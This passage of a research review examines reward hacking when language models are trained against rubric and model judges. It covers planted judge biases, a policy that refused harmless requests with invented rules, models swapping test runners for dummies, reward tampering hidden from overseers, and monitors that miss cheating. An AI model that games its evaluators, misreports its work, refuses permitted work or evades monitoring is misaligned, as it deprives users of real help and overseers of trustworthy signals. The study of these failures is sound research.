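A related habit can make a rare behaviour much more likely. Suppose a sentence of self-praise requires three choices: to add a closing remark, to make it about the answer, and to make it favourable. If each has a probability of one in a hundred, the sentence appears in one answer in a million. If training raises the first two to one in two, perhaps because the judge gives friendly summaries higher scores, the sentence appears in one answer in 400, or almost four times per step. Each intermediate habit has to raise the reward by itself, or at least not lower it.

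A model can learn reward hacking from fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of training with programmed checks, reports that examples of reward hacking in fine-tuning data lead to severe hacking in later reinforcement learning. Lyu and colleagues put these examples at about 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data.

A policy that reasons about how its answers will be scored could work out an exploit instead of finding every part of it by chance. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), where the reward came from an imperfect test, reasoning about the exploit became common around step 103, and sustained hacking followed around step 164. That order doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the hacking. In one example, the policy found a way past the test first and only later acknowledged that its output failed the task. The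 study used a programmed test, so the effect of such reasoning with rubric judges is still only a hypothesis.

Hacking also depends on the rest of the training recipe. *SimHack* (2026) reports that a policy which hacks more often at the start doesn't necessarily reach heavy hacking sooner, and that the same policy can behave very differently with another curriculum, learning rate or number of sampled answers. This is compatible with the findings of Lyu and colleagues, who compared patterns within runs that shared a recipe. A developer can use exposure to rank weaknesses within one planned run, but can't assume that timing predicted for one recipe will hold for another.

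A KL penalty should hold rare behaviours back. Under the idealised formula of Zhang and colleagues, which multiplies an answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, a behaviour of probability $p$ reaches about half of all answers when its reward exceeds that of the others by

$$\beta\ln(1/p).$$

For one in a million, this is 0.55 at the $\beta$ of 0.04 used by Shao's group and 0.14 at Mahmoud's 0.01. GRPO's protection is usually weaker, because dividing by a standard deviation below 1 enlarges the differences in reward but not the penalty. The formula also describes only where training ends up, not how long it takes.

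*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the only direct test among these studies. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1, and every policy gamed the judge much as the policy without a penalty did.

### Four biases planted in a rubric judge

To study how training finds weaknesses in rubric rewards, Wang and colleagues planted biases in the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second added 0.5 to the reward if the answer had the favoured feature. The biases favoured particular words or stock phrases (*lexical*), warm closing remarks (*tone*), a fixed three-part layout (*format*), and claims that the answer was good (*self-praise*).

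Wang and colleagues dated the onset to the step when the bonus added about 0.1 to the average score and the feature appeared in at least 15 to 30 per cent of top-scoring answers, depending on the threshold. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. About a fifth of all answers already received the bonus by then, so the onset marks when the feature started to be widely used, well after it first appeared.

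The last column shows the score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, for the VerInstruct policies and on HealthBench for the others. Before training, the scores were 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench.

| Training data | Planted bias | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
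| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | Not exploited | – | – |
| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Format | Not exploited | – | – |

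The policy exploited six of the eight biases. Wang and colleagues suggest that the features rewarded by the other two were too rare for it to find in the time available, since few instruction-following answers end with a warm remark and few medical answers follow a rigid layout.

They explain the order of the other six by how strongly each feature was associated with success. The *odds ratio* compares the odds of finding the feature in successful answers with the odds of finding it in failures, using the first 60 steps. If 20 per cent of successful answers contain self-praise and 32 per cent of failures do, the odds are 0.25 and 0.47, and the ratio is 0.53. Ordinary learning tends to spread a feature along with good answers if its ratio is above 1, but not if the ratio is low. Within each dataset, the biases with lower ratios took longer to emerge.

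Six runs are weak evidence for this rule. If onset had nothing to do with the odds ratio, both sets of three would still be in the predicted order one time in 36. The ratio also varies between runs with the same bias. For the lexical bias on HealthBench, it was 0.79, 0.91 and 0.87 with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. When calculated over the first 30 steps instead of 60, the ratio is 1.01 for the format bias on VerInstruct and 0.78 for the lexical bias on HealthBench, although the lexical exploit emerged 210 steps sooner. Above all, the odds ratio doesn't account for how common a feature is. Self-praise may have been slow to emerge simply because it was rare, which is how Wang and colleagues explain the two biases that the policy never exploited.

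A larger bonus brought the onset forward, but less than proportionally. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70 for the lexical bias on HealthBench, and from step 316 to step 262 for the format bias on VerInstruct. This is roughly as expected, because GRPO normalises advantages, which removes much of the difference in bonus size.

### When the policy can't easily repeat the behaviour

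Most of the exploits spread quickly after onset. The share of high-scoring HealthBench answers with the favoured phrase rose from 20 to 60 per cent in 18 steps. Only the format bias spread slowly. On VerInstruct, its share took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 per cent, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the layout was hard for the policy to produce. They asked the untrained Qwen3-4B directly for each feature 300 times. It produced the favoured words every time, the warm tone in 98.7 per cent of trials and self-praise in 95 per cent, but the layout in only 66 per cent. This supports the idea that an exploit must be repeatable, though a 66 per cent success rate doesn't obviously explain why a rise from 20 to 30 per cent took 140 steps. A fixed layout may also clash with formats that the instructions require, in which case the policy would lose ordinary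 credit when it earned the bonus.

### The damage to other abilities

All six exploiting policies scored below the policy trained without a bias. Self-praise was the slowest to emerge and did the most harm, leaving both policies well below their starting scores. The two HealthBench policies trained with the lexical and tone biases still finished slightly above their starting scores, so training against a biased judge did not always eliminate the real gains. Each comparison uses a single run, so small differences may be noise.

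On Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which a model compares pairs of answers, the damage often disappeared. The VerInstruct policy that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, against 8.5 for its unbiased counterpart, so a developer relying on this benchmark would have preferred the self-praising policy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the exploits may also work on the benchmark's judge.

### Finding the onset in training logs

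Wang and colleagues also built a detector, a language-model agent that reads saved answers, their scores and the rubrics. It can't see how much of a score came from the bonus. The agent samples early, middle and late steps, looks for a behaviour that has spread, measures how common it is, and then narrows the search to the steps where it began to spread quickly. They compared the detector with general coding agents and with a simpler monitor that reads 16 evenly spaced steps separately.

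| Detector | Total error over six runs, in steps | Error outside the accepted ranges | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Step-by-step monitor, Qwen3.5-plus | 217, over three runs | 172 | 3 |

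The first two rows use the same model, so the search procedure seems to help. The specialised agent cost about five cents per run. Of its 120 steps of error, 82 came from the format bias, which began gradually, and the agent's estimate there still fell within the accepted range. Its explanations were less reliable than its onset estimates. It attributed the lexical bias on HealthBench to growing length, although it cited the right phrase as evidence.

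All six test runs contained an exploit, because Wang and colleagues left out the two runs in which none emerged. Their comparison therefore gives no false-alarm rate, which a developer would need before halting a run on the agent's advice. The planted features also leave obvious traces in the wording. A policy that slowly learns to write vaguer answers, as happened in the runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, would be harder to catch this way.

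### Planted and natural biases

Developers often report self-praise from ordinary runs, yet it was the slowest of the planted biases to emerge. This may be partly because developers tend to report conspicuous exploits. The starting policies also differed, as Wang, Shi and colleagues trained a policy that had already imitated a teacher trying to maximise its score.

The amount of reward a bias adds may also matter. The planted bonus is the same for good and bad answers. With a natural bias, a claim of completeness can add credit only for criteria that the answer would otherwise fail, so it adds most when the answer would otherwise meet few of them. The order in which biases emerged here is therefore a poor guide to which real ones a policy will find first, and the step numbers should not be applied to other runs. A more transferable finding is that features can stay rare for hundreds of steps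 and then spread within a few dozen.

### An elaborate pattern that nobody planted

Liu and colleagues used judges with no planted bonus. The judges gave each answer an overall score from 0 to 9, following general rules rather than a rubric specific to the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B served as the gold judge, and Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models of various sizes to imitate its scores. Some of these training judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first.

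Policies trained against the non-reasoning judges eventually earned close to the maximum score from them, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges delayed this decline but did not prevent it. Policies trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept improving on the gold judge's scores, slowly at first and then much faster from somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000.

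The late surge came from an exploit rather than better answers. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B policy and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused harmless requests, invented a rule to justify the refusal, and added praise for it that appeared to come from someone else. The judges already had instructions to penalise manipulative answers. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target this pattern, but the judge kept giving it high scores.

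The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, the policy scored 89.6 per cent, close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4 per cent. A second policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, developed a different mixture of false endings, invented requirements and self-praise, and scored 90.8 per cent.

A policy is very unlikely to have written the whole pattern at once by chance. It could more plausibly have assembled the pattern from parts, since instruction-tuned models can already refuse requests and assess answers. The long delay before the surge fits this explanation, but Liu and colleagues do not trace the intermediate stages. A developer could test the explanation by searching the saved answers for partial versions of the pattern and having the training judge score each part separately.

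A judge's accuracy on fixed answers was a poor guide to what happened in training. One reasoning judge, with 8 billion parameters, was trained only with rewards for matching the gold judge's scores. Another, with 4 billion, was first trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. Both scored about 86 out of 100 for agreement with the gold judge, but the gold score fell for policies trained against the first and rose for those trained against the second. The second judge may have inherited the gold judge's weaknesses, so that whatever fooled one also fooled the other. Lyu and colleagues found a similar mismatch in mathematics, where policies trained on hard questions exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three of its runs and the less accurate one in a single run.

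One of Liu and colleagues' experiments used rubrics. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a list of criteria for each instruction, and a 14-billion-parameter judge used the list to give an overall score, without reasoning first. The rubrics raised the fine-tuned judge's agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7. The policies still earned high scores from the training judge and low ones from the gold judge, much as they had without rubrics. This counts as an exploit measured in training with a rubric-guided judge, although Liu and colleagues do not describe what those policies learned to write.

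## How serious the risk is

The risk depends on how often exploits arise and how much damage they do. The argument that the risk is serious has five premises, and different kinds of evidence support them.

| Premise | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Policies trained on rubrics exploit them in ordinary runs | Measurement, supported by developers' reports |
| Better judges shrink the problem but do not end it | Measurement, from a handful of runs |
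| Stronger policies will reach weaknesses so far shown only on fixed judges | Extrapolation |
| Developers will often fail to notice | Measured failures of the usual warning signs, and extrapolation about what developers do |
| The harm goes beyond padded or less accurate answers | Contested measurements from code tests, and extrapolation to rubrics |

Only the last premise is about severity. Without it, the argument still supports the milder conclusion that developers will release models whose answers are worse than one would expect from their scores.

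### Exploits in ordinary runs

The best evidence comes from training runs in which nobody planted a weakness. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the judge's score kept rising for about 200 steps after the reference judges' score had stopped rising. Yang and colleagues report the same divergence in *Rubric Dropout*, using newer policies and a different reference judge. Wang, Shi and colleagues saw claims of compliance spread to three-quarters of a policy's answers.

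Language models provided the reference judgements in nearly all of these studies, and doctors might accept some answers that strict models reject. But if the models were equally strict throughout a run, their strictness would not make the two scores diverge halfway through. Some cases are also easy to judge, such as an answer that says a derivation is complete without giving one.

It is therefore well established that exploits occur without anyone planting them. Their frequency is unknown because researchers chose some of these set-ups to study exploits.

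### What a better judge can fix

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge cut the number of new credits given wrongly to about a seventh and removed the upward trend. Further improvement may come more slowly. Before choosing their judges, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of all criteria that each candidate judge wrongly credited in an untrained policy's answers.

| Candidate judge | Medicine | Science |
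|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 31.0% |

GPT-5 was only slightly better than the two GPT-OSS models, so upgrading to it would leave most of the remaining errors. The same figures also support the view that the risk is smaller. GPT-OSS-20B has a sixth of the parameters of GPT-OSS-120B and made barely more errors, so a developer might get most of the protection from the smaller model. Errors that stay constant, as they did under GPT-OSS-120B, also do less harm than errors that grow.

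This defence relies on a judge's accuracy on an untrained policy's answers, which Liu and colleagues found doesn't reliably predict how well the judge will perform in training. The length of the run may matter too. Mahmoud's medical run against GPT-OSS-120B lasted about 450 steps. In Liu's experiments, where the same model was the gold judge, policies began to fool it on a large scale only between steps 700 and 1,000. The two recipes differ too much to compare directly, but a flat line over 450 steps doesn't show that a longer run would stay flat.

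Liu and colleagues nevertheless recommend judges that reason before scoring, because the gold judge rated policies trained with them much higher. This gain depended on training the judges on the gold judge's reasoning and giving them enough reasoning effort. Some of the gain was illusory, because these were the policies that learned to fool the gold judge.

Even a perfect judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Zhang and colleagues made their policies' gains last longer by improving only the rubrics.

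### Weaknesses that stronger policies might reach

The strings and commands that fool fixed judges have not appeared in any published rubric run described so far. The argument that stronger policies will find them is based on exploits that weaker ones have already found. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, learned a pattern of refusals and invented rules that fooled GPT-4.1, a much stronger model that had played no part in its training.

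In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two larger policies, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks that allowed cheating. In one set of tasks, they varied the tests in a way they believed made it impossible for a single trick to work every time. Both models found such a trick anyway, by replacing the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success. It didn't become their main trick.

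A policy may also learn about a trick from its training text. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking and presented it as acceptable. During later reinforcement learning, the model learned to cheat within 10 to 15 steps in nearly every run, sooner and more reliably than without the documents. In *Countdown-Code*, cheating learned from fine-tuning examples also spread beyond its original domain during reinforcement learning. Papers about attacks on judges are public, so future models will probably be trained on them. Whether this would lead a policy to use the attacks against a rubric judge is untested.

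Larger policies have not exploited rubric judges more than smaller ones. In Mahmoud's medical runs, the exploitation rate rose by about the same amount at every size, and in *Rubric Dropout* the largest policies received the least undeserved credit. A stronger policy can meet more criteria without exploiting the judge, so it has less to gain from undeserved credit. Yudelson and Ivanov also found that the models they trained were less resourceful than expected. On unfamiliar tasks, the models often tried one trick and then stopped.

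For rubrics, these comparisons only cover models up to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than those leading developers train in 2026. Size is only a rough guide to whether a policy can work out what its judge rewards. The premise is most plausible for claims, commands and templates, which consist of ordinary sentences, and least plausible for nonsense strings, because a more capable policy is no more likely to write one by chance. A developer could test the premise by training policies of increasing ability against the same frozen judge with known weaknesses, and recording which weaknesses each policy finds.

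### Signals that developers can miss

The training reward can keep rising after the answers stop improving, as it did in Mahmoud's runs with the weak judge, so a developer who watches only that reward has no reason to suspect an exploit.

Monitors that read the answers do better but are still unreliable. Wang and colleagues' step-by-step monitor missed three planted exploits, all in medical runs. When it also received the scores, it missed the same three and dated the others less accurately.

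Reading a policy's reasoning is also an unreliable way to detect cheating, at least in programming. In Yudelson and Ivanov's runs, GPT-OSS-120B often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, but Kimi K2.5 never announced it. In a UK AI Security Institute study, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found that with a stronger KL penalty, models more often reasoned towards an honest solution and then submitted a cheat.

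Better detectors are the best reason to doubt this premise. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2026) tests one on 1,200 human-labelled cases from language-model training. The detector found 78.6 per cent of the gamed cases, and 74.2 per cent of its alarms were correct. Its warnings came before the decline in quality, and using them to correct training raised the models' win rate with human judges by 8.3 points.

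The proportion of alarms that are correct depends on how common gaming is. If half of the labelled cases involved gaming, the published figures imply that the detector also raised an alarm on about 27 per cent of the cases without gaming. At that rate, if only one case in ten involved gaming, about three in four alarms would be false. That many false alarms would be tolerable if an alarm led to a quick second look, but not if it halted an expensive run.

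Developers clearly notice some exploits, as the published reports show. Regrading saved answers with a second judge would also have exposed the largest differences between the judges' scores at modest cost. Whether exploits go unnoticed therefore depends partly on how many developers do this, which the published studies don't report. A second judge using the same rubric would still miss anything the rubric omits.

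### From gaming rewards to other misconduct

Padded and inaccurate answers are a quality problem. A policy that learned to game its reward would pose a different kind of risk if it also became more willing to deceive people or evade oversight. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for broad misconduct that results from training on a narrow fault.

The best-known case for such a link is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025. They told a model about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments. According to later studies that tried to reproduce the result, Anthropic's model learned to cheat the tests, and in unrelated evaluations it then pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research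 and cooperated with malicious users.

Earlier evidence was mixed. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), a model progressed from flattering users to editing its own reward. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-4o learned to cheat at coding without becoming broadly misaligned. Yudelson and Ivanov also summarise *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), in which Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented conversations where an assistant games its tasks, many of them unrelated to computers.

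| Study | Model | What the model learned to game | Misconduct elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Anthropic models | Flattery, then staged tasks that rewarded worse cheating | Rare |
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | GPT-4o | Coding tasks, learned from examples | 0% on the main measure |
| Taylor and colleagues | Several models | Mixed tasks, learned from examples | In some models |
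| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude | Code tests | Strong and consistent |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models | Code tests | Inconsistent |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Code tests | Clear |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 | Code tests | Almost none |

None of these studies used a rubric judge as the reward.

Jose and Stastny provide the clearest independent support. They gave Llama-3.3-70B 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that honest solutions failed. The prompt described two ways to cheat. After 24 steps of GRPO, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Jose and Stastny measured misconduct by averaging ten scores, eight from an automated auditor that put the model through varied scenarios and two from scenarios in which it could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. The average rose as models learned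 to cheat, but not in runs where the model never did.

The same experiment shows that learning to cheat does not by itself lead to wider misconduct. When the prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this case, the models still learned to cheat but scored about the same on misconduct as models that hadn't. Training on synthetic documents with the same message did not have this effect. Models trained on the documents approved of reward hacking when asked, yet scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct after learning to cheat, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. A model's stated view of its exploits is therefore a poor guide to what else it has learned. These results come from one model and one training environment.

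Golechha and colleagues found much less consistent results. Their models usually learned to cheat, even when the prompt described the tricks and asked them not to use them, but wider misconduct was uneven and depended heavily on one test. In their most misaligned planned run, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model averaged 12.8 per cent over six tests. It scored 65 per cent on the test in which a trading assistant can frame a colleague to expand its own role, and averaged about 2 per cent on the other five. GPT-OSS-120B's rate of misconduct barely changed when it learned to cheat from a prompt.

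Golechha, Black and Bloom also failed to confirm that permission to cheat prevents the spread. The prompt that asked models to cheat produced the highest average rate of misconduct. In an exchange with a reader, one of the three agreed that the low rates and wide error bars make this result hard to interpret.

Yudelson and Ivanov present the most direct challenge. They told their models nothing about the available exploits, but the models discovered them during training and went on to attempt more cheating on unfamiliar tasks, including a game against a chess engine. On the six tests of misconduct used by MacDiarmid and colleagues, however, the models scored close to zero, except on one test that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed even before training. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke misconduct by telling GPT-OSS-120B that cheating was a sign of a misaligned model while continuing to reward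 it for cheating. About 50 steps of this training made no difference. Both models did become misaligned after direct fine-tuning on bad examples, so neither is immune.

Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that their models learned separate tricks rather than a general disposition to cheat. Documents about reward hacking might teach a model to treat the tricks as a single trait, and perhaps to associate it with malice. They also concede that their training may have been too weak. If the documents or prompts matter, rubric training is closer to their set-up, because policies usually discover rubric exploits without being told about them. But it also resembles the set-ups that produced misconduct, in that a policy can use one habit, such as self-praise, on almost every prompt.

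The way researchers measure misconduct adds further uncertainty. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then to resist further misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the recovered model again. The study used supervised training on bad advice, so it is not evidence about reward gaming, but the effect of length matters for any future test with rubrics because rubric training often makes answers much longer.

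A model may have changed internally even if it shows no misconduct. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that its version of GPT-4o showed more activity in an internal feature associated with a toxic persona, and describes this as a possible early warning.

Anthropic's 2024 experiment trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious dishonesty. The series began with flattery, the behaviour closest to a rubric exploit. Huang and colleagues saw policies use flattery to earn rubric credit. A later task rewarded altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave the model access to its own reward code for the first time. It edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and hid the edit in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. Training the model not to flatter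 substantially reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it.

The set-up was artificial. The developers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training and gave it a private space to plan. The checklist was a file that the model altered, not a rubric that a judge used to grade the model. The experiment shows that flattery can be the first step towards worse behaviour, but not that ordinary rubric training leads to such behaviour.

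No one appears to have published a test of whether exploiting a rubric judge leads to other misconduct. The closest evidence concerns lost skill. The medical policy that Wang and colleagues trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 3.3 on a general writing benchmark, compared with 4.1 for the policy trained without a bonus. Their other exploiting medical policies scored 4.0, so the effect wasn't general. They have published their code, so researchers could run existing misconduct tests on policies trained with and without each bias.

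Whether gaming a rubric would spread to other misconduct probably depends on the exploit. Ending a program before its tests run is clearly cheating, and Jose and Stastny think that models associate such behaviour with misalignment from their earliest training. An answer that only half meets a compound criterion has no such association, and the policy that wrote it had never seen the criterion. Falsely claiming to have finished a derivation, or inventing a rule to justify a refusal, is closer to deception. If the misconduct does spread, exploits like these two are the most likely source, but this is conjecture.

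### The same exploit in a chat and in a clinic

An exploit can cause serious harm without turning into misconduct, and the severity can differ enormously between settings where the exploit is equally likely. A chat assistant that pads a recipe with unnecessary advice wastes a minute of the reader's time, but a doctor in a hurry may look elsewhere or guess if an AI medical assistant explains acidosis at length and leaves out the dose.

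Most of the measured exploits come from medical and scientific questions, but these were research models, and nothing in the studies suggests that patients relied on them. Developers of medical products have more reason to pay for expert checks, which should make undetected exploits less likely, but any that remain would matter more. Mahmoud's policy produced more false claims as its answers grew longer, and a reader without medical training may be unable to tell which ones are false.

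Rubric training is also spreading to agents, which carry out tasks over several steps. Of the 19 methods that Shan and Shao compare in their survey, four train agents, three handle images and one handles audio. The growth measurements described so far cover only written answers. In a hypothetical case, an agent could claim in its report to have checked a file that it never opened, and a judge reading only the report would give it credit. The user would then have a false record of what the agent did as well as a poor answer.

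Safety training is another sensitive use. Shan and Shao describe methods that reward safe behaviour according to written rules. A policy that games these rules could look safe to the judge without being any safer in practice. It might resemble the policy in Liu's experiments that refused harmless requests and cited invented rules, though that policy wasn't being trained for safety.

### The case for a smaller risk

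The measurements so far are consistent with a modest risk. The highest exploitation rates occurred with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a cheap model that developers can replace. All the policies with measured exploits have at most 32 billion parameters. He et al. saw self-praise in the much larger Llama 4 Maverick but gave no rate.

Rubric training also produces real improvements. The published version of *Rubrics as Rewards* by Gunjal and colleagues reports relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond over common methods in which a judge rates answers directly. Human experts preferred the research plans from Goel's trained policy overall. Even Mahmoud's medical policy trained with the weak judge finished above its starting score on HealthBench.

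Developers found the conspicuous exploits and responded, often by adding one or two criteria. The documented damage is mostly to the quality of answers, which users can see and researchers can measure. Other ways of training on open-ended tasks also have weaknesses, since reward models learn superficial preferences too. The fair comparison is with those methods, so an exploit under a rubric doesn't show that the developer should have used something else.

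Much of this case is sound. The gains show that an exploit need not ruin a run, but they don't show that exploits are harmless, since Mahmoud's medical policy improved much less with the weak judge than with the strong one. Mahmoud and colleagues say cheap judges remain common, so results with GPT-4o-mini are relevant to practice. The patches address only the exploits that developers noticed.

Because the policies studied were small, the risk from larger ones is uncertain. Larger policies may earn more reward without exploiting the rubric, as the trend in *Rubric Dropout* suggests, or they may find exploits that smaller ones can't. The argument that the risk is limited is stronger on severity. The documented exploits of rubrics have produced answers that are misleading, bloated or less accurate, and nobody has shown one leading to sabotage or an attempt to escape oversight.

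### What the published record leaves out

Published studies make the problem look smaller than it is. Developers seldom write up failed training runs, so some of the worst exploits may never appear in print. Developers who look only for sudden jumps in reward, as Huang and colleagues did, will also miss exploits that raise it gradually.

Other pressures push published work towards overstating the risk. A paper that proposes a remedy is more persuasive if the problem looks serious, and most of the developers' accounts of exploits accompany a remedy. Researchers who study exploits also choose conditions in which they expect to find them, such as a lenient judge or a planted bonus. Research on wider misconduct is also selective. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that they hand-picked their most striking transcripts, and they took the checkpoints for most of their tests from just after cheating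 had peaked.

Selective publication could make exploits look much more or less common than they are. Suppose that one rubric run in ten contains a conspicuous exploit. If developers publish half of the runs with exploits but only a tenth of the others, 36 per cent of published runs will contain an exploit. If they instead abandon most of the runs with exploits and publish only one in twenty of them, along with half of the others, the share will be about 1 per cent.

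This kind of selection can't explain away the measured exploits, because a few careful measurements are enough to show that exploits happen. But it makes the number of published cases almost useless for estimating how often they happen. To estimate the rate, a developer would need to decide in advance to regrade saved answers from every run, then publish all the results, including those from runs where nothing went wrong.
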